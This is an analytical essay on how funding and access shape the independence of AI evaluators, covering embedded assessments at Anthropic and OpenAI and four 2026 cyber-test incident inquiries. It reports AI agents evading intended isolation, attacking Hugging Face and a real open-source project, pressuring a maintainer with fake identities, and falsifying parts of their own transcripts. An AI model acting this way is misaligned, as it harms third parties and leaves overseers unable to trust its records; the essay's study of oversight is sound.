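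Epoch AI is a non-profit that tracks AI progress and builds benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems for comparing models. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donations since 2022 with stated amounts totalling about $50.1 million. About $47.8 million of this, or 96%, came from Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy. The largest grant, of $22.7 million, arrived in October 2026. The list leaves out donations below $70,000 and gives no amount for one grant from Schmidt Sciences, but these gaps are unlikely to change Coefficient Giving's share much.

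Epoch AI also does paid work for developers. It has evaluated models for Google DeepMind and xAI, run a small pilot for Anthropic and built FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, for OpenAI. It aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants so that donors don't subsidise its clients. Before taking on a project, it considers whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it publishes. It also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares, so it profits when the industry does well.

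The best-known dispute over an evaluator's funding concerns FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that Epoch AI published in November 2024, with problems written by dozens of mathematicians. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of the problems, while earlier models had solved less than 2%. Epoch AI did not publicly disclose that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark until then. Some of the mathematicians had not known that OpenAI was funding their work. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions, and critics worried that it could have used them to train its models.

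Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch AI's leaders, replied that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material, and that Epoch AI was withholding a separate set of problems from OpenAI to check the scores of OpenAI's models. Epoch AI's agreement with OpenAI had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch. Besiroglu accepted that Epoch AI had made a mistake and should have pushed harder for the right to tell the mathematicians.

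None of this shows that Epoch AI favoured OpenAI in its results. When it tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, it published a score that its client would hardly have welcomed, about 10%, which was far below OpenAI's own figure. The comparison is imperfect, because OpenAI had tested a different version of the model with more computing power, and the set of problems had changed.

Epoch AI's mistake was to let a funder control what others knew about the funding. It now promises to disclose research sponsorship and data-access agreements with industry. It has continued to work for OpenAI, which in 2026 paid for an audit of FrontierMath's data and for software to check answers to a new collection of unsolved problems.

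### A public evaluator

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government, so it doesn't need fees from developers or grants from philanthropists. It has enough money to support other evaluators, including METR. But it has relied on developers' agreement to test their unreleased models, so public funding has not guaranteed it access.

Public funding removes an evaluator's commercial motive to please a client, but ministers have interests too. In 2025 the British government signed partnership agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, partly in the hope of attracting investment and using AI in public services. A government that wants a developer to open offices in London may not want its own institute to embarrass that developer, and it could cut the institute's budget. An evaluator inside a ministry therefore needs some protection from the minister.

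### METR inside Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic gave METR staff "employee-like" access to the company. Embedded assessors can follow a model through training, read internal documents and question employees, so they can see much more than an outside tester who receives a finished model for two weeks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic supplied a team of six with equipment and workspace. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) explains that METR publishes its own conclusions and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can, however, require redactions.

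METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had no veto, but it had the right to redact any non-public information. It let METR share its main conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

Anthropic said it made the redactions because the material could help other developers move faster, which is plausible for a report on this subject. METR had kept the right to say when Anthropic used its redaction powers and whether a finding depended heavily on the missing material. It included a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

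Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they can't check METR's reasoning. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine it. Even an honest evaluator can favour a company without noticing when making this kind of judgment. If the evidence had been public, a researcher with no connection to Anthropic could have disagreed with METR's interpretation.

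METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public information could appear in the public version.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had proposed embedded evaluators in September and compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Gyges rejects the comparison because Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it. A bank can't remove its supervisor after a critical report. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced its terms, which answer part of the criticism by letting METR publish without an Anthropic veto. The arrangement still depends on Anthropic's willingness to let METR in.

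### Four assessors inside OpenAI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described this pilot as much more restrictive than Altman's promise. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask assessors to delay publication.

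Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has published its terms in the most detail. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff have six weeks from early December to review how OpenAI tests its models for deception and similar behaviour. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and workspace. OpenAI also approves each staff member and decides whether to grant any further access they request.

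Transluce will say publicly which requests OpenAI refused and how those refusals affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive Transluce's unredacted report. But the agreement bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The pilot covers at least one such model, so if it proved to be the most deceptive, Transluce could tell the committee but not the public.

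Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they have not settled the details. Transluce will probably be negotiating those terms while it writes its first report. It has no fee to lose, but it could miss out on the additional access if the report annoys OpenAI.

Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to undermine the methods meant to control them. Apollo says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that it insisted on the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. According to terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI cannot demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. But it can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence on which a finding depends.

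Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that her team dropped a test because the model kept failing it. She may be wrong, in which case the rule would stop Apollo from publishing a mistake. But if she is right and nobody wrote the decision down, Apollo may need OpenAI's confirmation to report it. Apollo can at least disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

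Apollo and OpenAI have also published research together, including tests of OpenAI's own training methods. This familiarity helps Apollo know where to look, but factory auditors found slightly fewer violations when their team included someone who had visited the factory before. A second evaluator with no history at OpenAI would be a useful check on Apollo's findings.

METR's first assessment at OpenAI concerns the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI chose the run and METR can't choose a different one, but METR will set its own priorities within it.

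Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models, is the least like an independent assessor. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make improvements, although it will also publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire's founders value their independence, but the company still has an unusually strong reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, which might one day offer to buy it.

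### What do philanthropists want?

Donors can influence evaluators too. Many donors who fund AI evaluation worry about dangerous AI and may prefer evaluators who share their fears. An evaluator that kept finding little danger might struggle to renew its grants, even if it were right. Donors who own shares in a developer could have a financial interest in evaluators finding little danger, and some of these donors also worry about dangerous AI.

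Some funders of AI evaluators have also invested in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who has funded work on AI risk for years, led the company's first large investment round in 2021. He has given Epoch AI $600,000 and backs the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has supported both Epoch AI and METR. Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt invested in the same round. Moskovitz's fortune funds most of Coefficient Giving's grants, and Schmidt Sciences supports METR and Epoch AI. METR's ban covers gifts from developers' employees but not from developers' investors.

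*Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an anonymous newsletter article from 2026, describes several more of these ties. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. The article found no evidence that he had influenced Coefficient Giving's grants since joining. (Its account of the grant-maker's finances is less reliable. It gives the same total of $336 million once for AI safety alone and once for all causes.)

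The article's most useful case is SaferAI, which rates developers' safety practices and is funded mainly by Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic. SaferAI has consistently ranked Anthropic first. Bias towards Tallinn's investment would explain this, but so would Anthropic having the best practices. SaferAI has lowered Anthropic's score three times, from 2.2 out of 5 to the equivalent of 1.7, so it is evidently willing to criticise the company, but this doesn't show whether it would ever rank another developer higher.

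Evaluators have some answers to these worries. METR's *Why donate?* argues that a wide range of independent donors keeps its evaluations trustworthy, and METR's record offers some support. Its randomised trial found that experienced programmers overestimated how much AI tools helped them, and donors who fear rapid AI progress might have preferred a different result. Epoch AI does no lobbying and takes no position on whether AI progress is good, a question on which its staff disagree.

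Having many donors helps only if they are independent of one another. METR could lose any one of several foundations and continue operating, while Epoch AI would struggle to replace Coefficient Giving. Grants can also stop quickly. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that Redwood Research's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024. The drop may only reflect the timing of large grants, and Redwood survived on its savings, but an evaluator without savings would have had to close.

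Evaluators' reliance on philanthropy may soon tie them more directly to developers. In January 2026, Anthropic's seven founders pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. They named no recipients, but AI safety groups are obvious candidates. METR's rule would exclude a gift from the founders themselves, but it might allow a grant from a pooled fund they had given to, if the fund's managers chose METR on their own.

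A donor has less control over a particular finding than a developer does. Coefficient Giving, for example, cannot withdraw access to a model halfway through a test or redact a page of the report. Donors have more influence over which evaluators exist and which questions they study, mainly through their choice of what to fund.

### Who pays and who controls the findings

In all the embedded arrangements, the developer chose its assessors and can decline to invite them back. The arrangements differ more in who pays, who controls access and who decides what becomes public.

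| | Who pays? | Who sets the scope and access? | Who controls publication? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Donors; Anthropic supplies tokens, equipment and workspace | Anthropic grants employee-like access | METR, subject to redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Donors | OpenAI chose the training run; METR sets priorities within it | METR, subject to redactions and delays |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Apollo generally asks for market-rate fees | Both, by agreement | Apollo, subject to redactions and to OpenAI confirming staff conversations |
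| Transluce at OpenAI | No fee; OpenAI covers computing | OpenAI decides on each request | Transluce, subject to redactions; nothing on internal-only models |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | No common standard yet | No common standard yet |
| Epoch AI | Mostly Coefficient Giving, plus fees from developers | Epoch AI, except in commissioned work | Epoch AI seeks full editorial control |
| Irregular | Investors and developers | Developers, as clients | OpenAI has chosen which findings to report in its own documents |
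| UK AI Security Institute | British taxpayers | The institute and developers, by agreement | The institute, within those agreements |

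## Who investigates AI incidents, and on whose terms?

In four inquiries into AI incidents in 2026, the organisation whose model or test had gone wrong either investigated itself or chose the outside investigator. METR, which takes no money from developers, led two of them. Its staff admitted in the first report, on an incident at OpenAI, that wanting to keep developers cooperating had influenced how they drafted it.

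All the incidents happened during tests of whether models can carry out cyberattacks. Developers and evaluators usually switch off some safeguards for these tests to find out what a model could do without them.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Roughly 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

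OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to look into the agents' behaviour. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own account.

They took no fee, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. METR could easily have paid for this from the donations it receives, but other help from OpenAI would have been harder to buy. OpenAI let the team process text at up to ten times the original speed limit, and supplied a version of its GPT-5.6 Sol model without the filters that had at first obstructed an analysis of hacking.

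OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gave a shorter period, 7 to 13 July, which some critics repeated. The difference is small in practice because nearly all the records the team saw dated from 7 July or later.

The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six closely resembled questions that METR had published the day before, and OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. That question was reasonable, and the test had contributed. Its designers estimated that 30–40% of its targets were impossible to attack in the intended way, which encouraged agents to look for ways to cheat. But the seven questions did not cover how OpenAI's training had produced agents that would respond to an impossible task by attacking another company, so readers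 learned more about the test's faults than about OpenAI's.

Access improved as the inquiry went on. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit, and the team began with about 80 transcripts (records of what an agent did and how it reasoned) that OpenAI had selected. According to the timeline that Wijk and colleagues published, OpenAI added about 200 more during the visit. In their first draft, the team still warned that they could not draw confident conclusions, and OpenAI invited them back for two more days. In their second draft, they warned that the transcripts covered only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI checked, put the share at roughly 30%, and invited them back again to study about 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simple search.

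By the end, the team had records of over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board during the attack. They discovered only on the third visit that some agents had falsified small parts of their own transcripts. A report based on the two planned days would have missed this.

However, they never got to use the main model, which ran about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers could not use it either.

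The team could describe the general scope and terms of the inquiry, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. For example, OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version of the report had more than 100. The team paraphrased some of the others, and said that the report noted any other redactions that mattered to their conclusions. OpenAI also commented on drafts, and the team changed some of the emphasis and tone in response. These changes, unlike marked redactions, aren't visible to readers.

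The inquiry left large parts of the incident unexamined. It did not cover the agents' use of unauthorised message boards since May, or their continued break-ins to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. It also did not consider whether the agents would have done something worse or whether OpenAI had responded well. OpenAI's response matters because the company took at least a week to realise that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. By then, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

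Critics said that nobody in another industry would call this inquiry independent, because OpenAI limited the questions, supplied the evidence and could redact the report. Defenders replied that the inquiry was much better than having only OpenAI's version. The defenders have a good case on the seven questions, where the team tested how complete its evidence was and obtained far more of it. But the critics are right that the report can't support a judgment of OpenAI's overall conduct. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's account before publication, and checking it was not part of their job.

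The free computing also influenced how the investigators worked. Three people could not read more than a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that had run the other 5% or so of the attacking agents. Wijk and colleagues found that it often accepted the agents' point of view uncritically, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. The investigation therefore had the problem of shared blind spots that Ghanem and Al-Bander describe, although its human members took no payment. A rival developer's model might have been a better check, if OpenAI had been willing to let it read confidential records.

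### Irregular and its clients' models

Irregular, which developers pay to test their models, built an exercise around a fictional company whose name turned out to match a real internet domain. The exercise allowed internet access, and models broke into the real site's systems in a few runs.

Irregular investigated its own part in this and published the results in *Addressing Recent Incidents*. It presumably paid for the work itself, though the developers whose models were involved are among its customers. It also chose the scope, concentrating on this one exercise. It said "a few" customers were involved but did not name them. Anthropic was evidently one, because Irregular dates the first customer's disclosure to 30 July, the day Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

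Irregular did not mention giving clients a right to redact its account, but it waited to publish until all the relevant clients had commented publicly. The delay may have been ordinary courtesy, and it gave everyone time to notify the victims. It also let the clients be the first to tell the public whether the model or the test was to blame.

Irregular blamed the test, attributing the choice of name to human error. It said the incident revealed nothing particularly notable about any model's capabilities or behaviour, because the real site's security was so weak that most frontier models could have broken in. Anthropic later judged its own model more harshly. In what appears to be the same incident, it found that Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised the target as a real company and recklessly attacked it without checking whether it was allowed to.

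A paid evaluator therefore judged a client's model less harshly than the client itself did. Irregular may not have been trying to please anyone, since its explanation did not reflect well on it and Anthropic had also taken a milder view in July. But customers rely on an evaluator to notice worrying behaviour, and here the developer's own later work identified it.

It is unclear from Irregular's account whether commercial pressure contributed to the mistake. Irregular says it typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete a round of tests, which can include thousands of simulations. An outside investigator could have asked both Irregular and its clients whether the clients' deadlines left too little time to check the set-up. Irregular described its audit as unfinished and promised a paper on better practices. It also recommended that organisations agree in advance how to share transcripts after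 an incident.

### The UK AI Security Institute's own test

On 28 July, security staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data transfers from its research systems during a cyber test. AI agents had tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and had created fake online identities to pressure its maintainer.

AISI investigated first and disclosed in its *Incident Report* that it had given the agents access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported that the institute reviewed 122 runs of seven models. *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reported that the rogue agents ran on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. On 23 October, AISI published a longer study, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which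 focused on the most serious case, involving Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic published a separate assessment that month.

British taxpayers paid for AISI's work and Anthropic paid for its own. Each set its own scope and had evidence the other lacked. AISI had run the test and kept the records, while Anthropic knew how it had trained the model. AISI controlled its own report, subject to any limits in its agreements with developers, and Anthropic controlled its own assessment, so neither had sole control over what the public learned.

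AISI and Anthropic also had opposite interests, because a fault in the model would reflect badly on Anthropic and a fault in the test would reflect badly on AISI. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, pointed out that the model "had been deliberately given internet access". But each organisation also reported things that counted against it. AISI disclosed its permissive set-up, and Anthropic wrote in the same post that the incidents reflected motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions, as well as a failure of operational security. These admissions are more believable than anything either organisation said in its own defence.

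Neither account is an outside assessment of AISI's decisions, such as how closely to monitor agents with open internet access. AISI is independent of Anthropic, so it is well placed to investigate Anthropic's model. But it is in the same position as Irregular when it investigates its own supervision of the test.

### METR's inquiry at Anthropic

In four incidents, Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems during cyber tests that were supposed to have no internet connection. Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration and said the same outside partner, evidently Irregular, had built all the tests.

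Anthropic investigated the incidents itself before signing an agreement in September for METR to conduct an independent inquiry. It had disclosed three incidents in July after searching roughly 141,000 transcripts. In August, gathering transcripts for METR led it to realise that this search had missed some transcripts, and it found a fourth incident among them. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and reported nothing else as serious.

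METR's standing policy rules out a fee. Its agreement with Anthropic gives it broad access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information. The agreement initially lasts eight weeks, and both sides must agree to any extension. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary, but the agreement doesn't guarantee this.

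It is less clear how much METR will be able to publish, and Anthropic's past use of its powers is an uncertain guide. Anthropic had the right to veto a METR review of part of its August risk report but removed nothing, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had no veto over METR's November study but redacted most of the key evidence.

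This probably happened because Jurkovic and colleagues relied on a single internal report, while the November study drew on sensitive details of Anthropic's research. An incident inquiry with wide access may be more like the November study. The more an investigator's conclusions rest on confidential evidence, the more a company with a right to redact can remove, even if it can't block the report.

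The inquiry's results do not seem to be public yet. As of 5 November, METR's list of updates included nothing from it, although this is weak evidence because the list also left out the Hugging Face report. Anthropic's own account is the fullest so far.

That account is more critical than one might expect from a company investigating itself. In July, Anthropic had called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe that their targets were simulated. It later reran the models from different points in the incidents, changed the evidence they were given and examined their internal activity. Claude Mythos 5 did not meaningfully change its behavior when it was clearer that its target was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and biased towards explanations that justified continuing, and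 that it had relied too heavily on their stated beliefs.

Anthropic's change of mind shows that a company can correct itself against its own interest. Had it stopped at the July account, the public would have been left with the milder explanation. Rerunning the models helped to overturn Anthropic's first explanation, which suggests that METR lost a useful test by not having OpenAI's main model.

### How the inquiries measure up

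On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, METR published a list of what a thorough investigation should cover. According to The Decoder's summary, investigators should determine which models were involved, how the agents reasoned, whether they deceived anyone or colluded, and whether they would have done worse in other circumstances. They should also determine whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the causes.

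METR wants independent researchers to lead the investigation or at least review it in depth. They should be able to run all the models involved, read complete transcripts or reconstruct the incident, interview staff and search the training data. They could learn more by removing parts of the training data and seeing how the model's behaviour changes.

| What METR asks for | METR at OpenAI | Irregular | AISI | METR at Anthropic |
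|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent researchers lead or review in depth | Yes, within OpenAI's limits | No | Partly: independent of Anthropic, but not of its own test | Yes |
| Ability to run all the models involved | No: main model unavailable | Ran them in its own tests | Ran them in its own test | Unclear |
| Complete records | Nearly, for the main message board during the attack | Held its own logs | Held its own logs | Wide access promised |
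| Interviews with staff | Yes, with nine researchers | Its own staff only | Its own staff; Anthropic studied its model separately | Promised |
| Access to training data and study of causes | Out of scope | No | Only Anthropic had the data | Unclear |

None of the three completed inquiries meets every condition on the list. METR's work at OpenAI comes closest, but it lacked access to the main model and did not cover the causes of the agents' behaviour. The inquiry at Anthropic could do better, but so far that judgment is based only on promised access.

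METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one can give the public basic facts sooner. By that standard, the OpenAI inquiry was a reasonable first stage, but a first stage is a poor substitute for a full investigation if the company being investigated decides whether there will be a second stage.

METR also has an interest in this list, since it is an obvious candidate to carry out the investigations it recommends. The list, at least as The Decoder describes it, mostly covers how AI agents behave and why. An inquiry could satisfy every item without establishing when managers first knew of a problem or whether they warned the victim promptly. Those questions may matter more to Hugging Face than the agents' reasoning.

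### Why an unpaid investigator still needs goodwill

METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it needed OpenAI's consent to enter the building, see each set of transcripts and publish non-public information. Wijk and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that METR's work depends on strong relationships with companies, and that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. They wrote that these considerations "impacted judgment calls we made" during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stood by their substantive conclusions.

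An investigator in this position has several reasons to be careful about offending the company. On 12 August, OpenAI sent its comments and redactions on the second draft and invited the team back to see more evidence. The team was therefore considering OpenAI's requested changes while it still needed OpenAI's help to finish the inquiry. METR also wanted future access, and within weeks of publication it was negotiating work with Anthropic, which could see how METR had treated OpenAI.

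The worry about discouraging other developers is different because it is public-spirited. If Cotra had planned to retire the day after the report came out, she would no longer have needed anyone's support for her career, but she might still have softened a criticism so that the next developer would let another investigator in. Secure funding or a single term for investigators would not reduce this motive.

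Readers can't tell from the footnote how much the report changed. The team may have rewritten a few harsh sentences or made something important less prominent. Disclosure lets readers know there was pressure, but they have to guess how far to adjust for it, as the participants in the coin-jar experiment did.

The right to describe an inquiry's limits can give investigators some power to reduce them. OpenAI wanted a report that people would believe, and it had agreed at the start that the team could describe the scope and terms. When the team wrote in its drafts that the evidence was incomplete, OpenAI twice provided more, evidently because it preferred this to publishing the report with those warnings.

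This works only if a company has invited an investigator and cares whether the public believes the result. A developer that expects a damaging report can decline to invite anyone, or choose an investigator known for mild criticism. As with factories that hired lenient pollution auditors, the choice could favour the company even if the investigator never changed a finding to please it.

Gyges argued in September that METR does not have enough staff to check Anthropic, and METR's need to hand so much of the OpenAI analysis to an AI model supports this concern. METR can use its donations to hire more people, but not to buy the right of entry that air-crash investigators have by law.

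Developers could remove some of the pressure by agreeing on terms with a named investigator before an incident happens. The agreement could give the investigator a right to the relevant records and models, set rules for redaction, and let the investigator extend the inquiry without the developer's permission. Developers would find it harder to tailor the terms to an embarrassing incident in advance. A developer could still decline to renew the agreement afterwards, so the investigator would have reason to worry about losing future work.

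## How far does the evidence from courts apply to AI evaluators?

Nobody seems to have measured whether AI evaluators favour the developers they depend on. The case for expecting it rests on what happens to judges and other professionals, and carrying that evidence over to AI takes four premises:

1. People who need a party's future support lean towards that party.
2. Evaluators need developers' future support.
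3. Evaluators' work leaves enough discretion for a lean to change the findings.
4. Nothing offsets the pull.

The argument is strong for evaluators who test unreleased models with a developer's permission, but much weaker for those who test models anyone can download.

### Leaning towards the client

Most of the evidence on judges comes from those who run for office, so it might reflect something peculiar to politics. Expert witnesses are a closer match for AI evaluators, because one side hires them to assess technical evidence.

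In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files for risk. They led some to believe that the prosecution had hired them and others that the defence had. Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores, by up to 0.85 standard deviations. At that difference, the average prosecution expert scores an offender higher than about 80% of defence experts do.

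In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) gave 159 psychologists and psychology students a summary of a child abuse case and told each of them, at random, that the defence, the alleged victim's side or the court had hired them. The groups' ratings of the child's credibility did not differ significantly, but the defence group put more weight on evidence against the child's statement than the group hired by the alleged victim's side did. Similarly, an AI evaluator could reach the same verdict on a model whoever paid, but emphasise different evidence depending on who did.

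Neither experiment separated the effect of loyalty to the current client from the effect of hoping for more work. The studies of lame-duck judges separated the two at least roughly, and found that judges favoured donors less once they could not run again. The premise therefore looks sound, although the size of the effect varies widely between settings.

### How much evaluators need developers

Kalkar and colleagues write that independent evaluation currently relies on the goodwill of a small group of companies. The small number makes an evaluator's position worse than a judge's. In Kang and Shepherd's data, a justice's campaign raised about $479,000 on average, so a $10,000 donor supplied about 2%. An evaluator with four equal clients gets 25% of its fees from each. Developers compete with one another, so one might welcome a harsh report about a rival, but it would also notice how the evaluator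 had treated a company that gave it access.

A developer can often end an evaluator's access at any time, whereas a donor disappointed with a judge usually has to wait years for the next election. Even people who test models already on sale risk losing their accounts. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 asking for a "safe harbor" to protect independent evaluators.

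Adan and colleagues examined 12 African evaluation projects and found that teams who designed their own tests but did not control the computing, data, funding or model access had at most partial independence. This finding is partly true by definition, because the study counts the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. But it does show how common it is for evaluators outside the best-known groups to design tests without controlling the resources they need.

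Evaluators don't need a developer's permission to test an open-weight model, because the developer has published the files needed to run it. Any evaluator with enough computing power can test the model, and the developer can't withdraw access after an unfavorable report. This differs from courts, where a judge must win a seat before doing the job.

### Room for discretion

Even a test score that looks like a simple measurement can depend heavily on the evaluator's choices. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test in which the model Gemma-4 answered 1,000 questions, but the scoring software could read only two of the answers, both of them correct. Counting only readable answers gives a score of 100%, while counting all 1,000 questions gives 0.2%.

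Few people would trust a score based on two answers. But on another task, the same choice of scoring rule changed the score of a model called Foundation-Sec from 43.4% to 82.8%, and a reader could easily accept either figure without question. Both rules are defensible, since one measures how often the model's usable answers are right and the other measures how often the model is useful.

People tend to use this kind of freedom in their own favour. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) examined embedding models, which turn text into numbers so that software can search and compare it. For most of these models, the score the developer had reported was higher than the model's median score across a range of plausible instructions. A developer might honestly have kept whichever instruction worked best during development. An evaluator hoping for another contract could make the same choice without intending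 to favour the developer.

Evaluators must also decide how to treat missing evidence. Buck Shlegeris says that AI Lab Watch, a website that rated developers, at first gave Google a poor security score because the company had disclosed little, which made the ratings less credible to some people at Google DeepMind. But if evaluators make a best guess about what a company hasn't disclosed, companies with bad practices have a reason to stay silent. Since there are good arguments for either approach, an outsider would struggle to tell whether an evaluator had chosen the lenient one to please a client.

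An evaluator often has more freedom than a judge to choose what to examine. Litigants bring disputes to a court, and a judge can't turn a fraud case into a case about something else. An evaluator can spend a two-week evaluation on a model's chemistry knowledge and never test whether the model deceives its users. The report could then favour the developer even if every result in it were accurate. The experiments on expert witnesses would not detect this kind of favour, because all the participants received the same case.

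Standardised methods leave less room for bias. According to Otzipka and Volbert, the forensic experts in the earlier experiment showed more bias when they used a psychopathy checklist that relies on clinical judgment than when they used a more standardised tool. AI evaluators could fix their tests and scoring rules before seeing any results, but tests chosen in advance may miss whatever is new about a model.

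Using another AI model as the judge does not remove the problem. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) tested models from seven companies and found that those from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI favored their own creators. It found no evidence of this in models from Google, Meta and Alibaba. The study examined how models describe company controversies, which is quite different from grading safety tests, but an evaluator that uses a developer's model to grade that developer should still check for the same partiality. Using many AI graders may help less than expected. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite research in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided only about as much independent evidence as two.

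### What could offset the pull

Other people can repeat many AI tests, but nobody can rerun a trial under a different judge. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) matched 824 scores measured by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, with scores that developers had reported on the same 13 benchmarks. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes automatically flagging cases where two organisations' scores for the same model differ by more than 5% of the scale. An evaluator who expects such comparisons has a good reason not to distort a score. Gujarat's pollution auditors had the same reason once somebody began re-measuring their readings.

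Repeating an evaluation is a useful check only if someone does it. *The novelty exposed* (2026) looked at 40 technical reports on open-weight models and found that only eight included any third-party evaluation, though outsiders may have tested the other models later. Outsiders cannot repeat the work at all if the model is unreleased or the conclusion is based on redacted documents. If the evaluator never ran the test, they also have no score to compare with their own.

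Reputation may also offset the pressure on evaluators to be lenient. A judge gains little by being known as hard on donors, but an evaluator can become well known for finding dangers that developers missed, and philanthropists who worry about AI may reward that. This doesn't ensure that evaluators will be accurate, because one whose income depends on a reputation for severity has a reason to make an ambiguous result sound alarming.

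Evaluators have a clear advantage over judges because they have no election to fund. A candidate whose opponent raises $5 million may feel she needs as much, and this competition has no obvious limit. An evaluator needs only enough for salaries and computing, and METR has shown that donors other than developers can provide it.

So evaluators have offsets to financial pressure that judges lack. But they are weakest in embedded assessments and incident inquiries, where the evaluator sees evidence that nobody else can check and needs the developer's consent to see more.

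### What researchers have measured

Existing research comes close to the question of funding bias but does not answer it. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) built a simulation in which language models play developers, funders and regulators, and used it to study whether benchmarks should keep their questions secret. They mention the effect of evaluators' independence on the market as one of several questions that are hard to study in real life, because answering them requires knowing what would have happened under a different arrangement. They present the simulation as a source of hypotheses for others to test.

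*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) analysed about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share with industry funding rose from under 2% in 2015 to over 11% in 2020, and these papers mostly cited other industry-funded work. The study measured who cites whom, so it can't show whether a paper's results favoured its funder.

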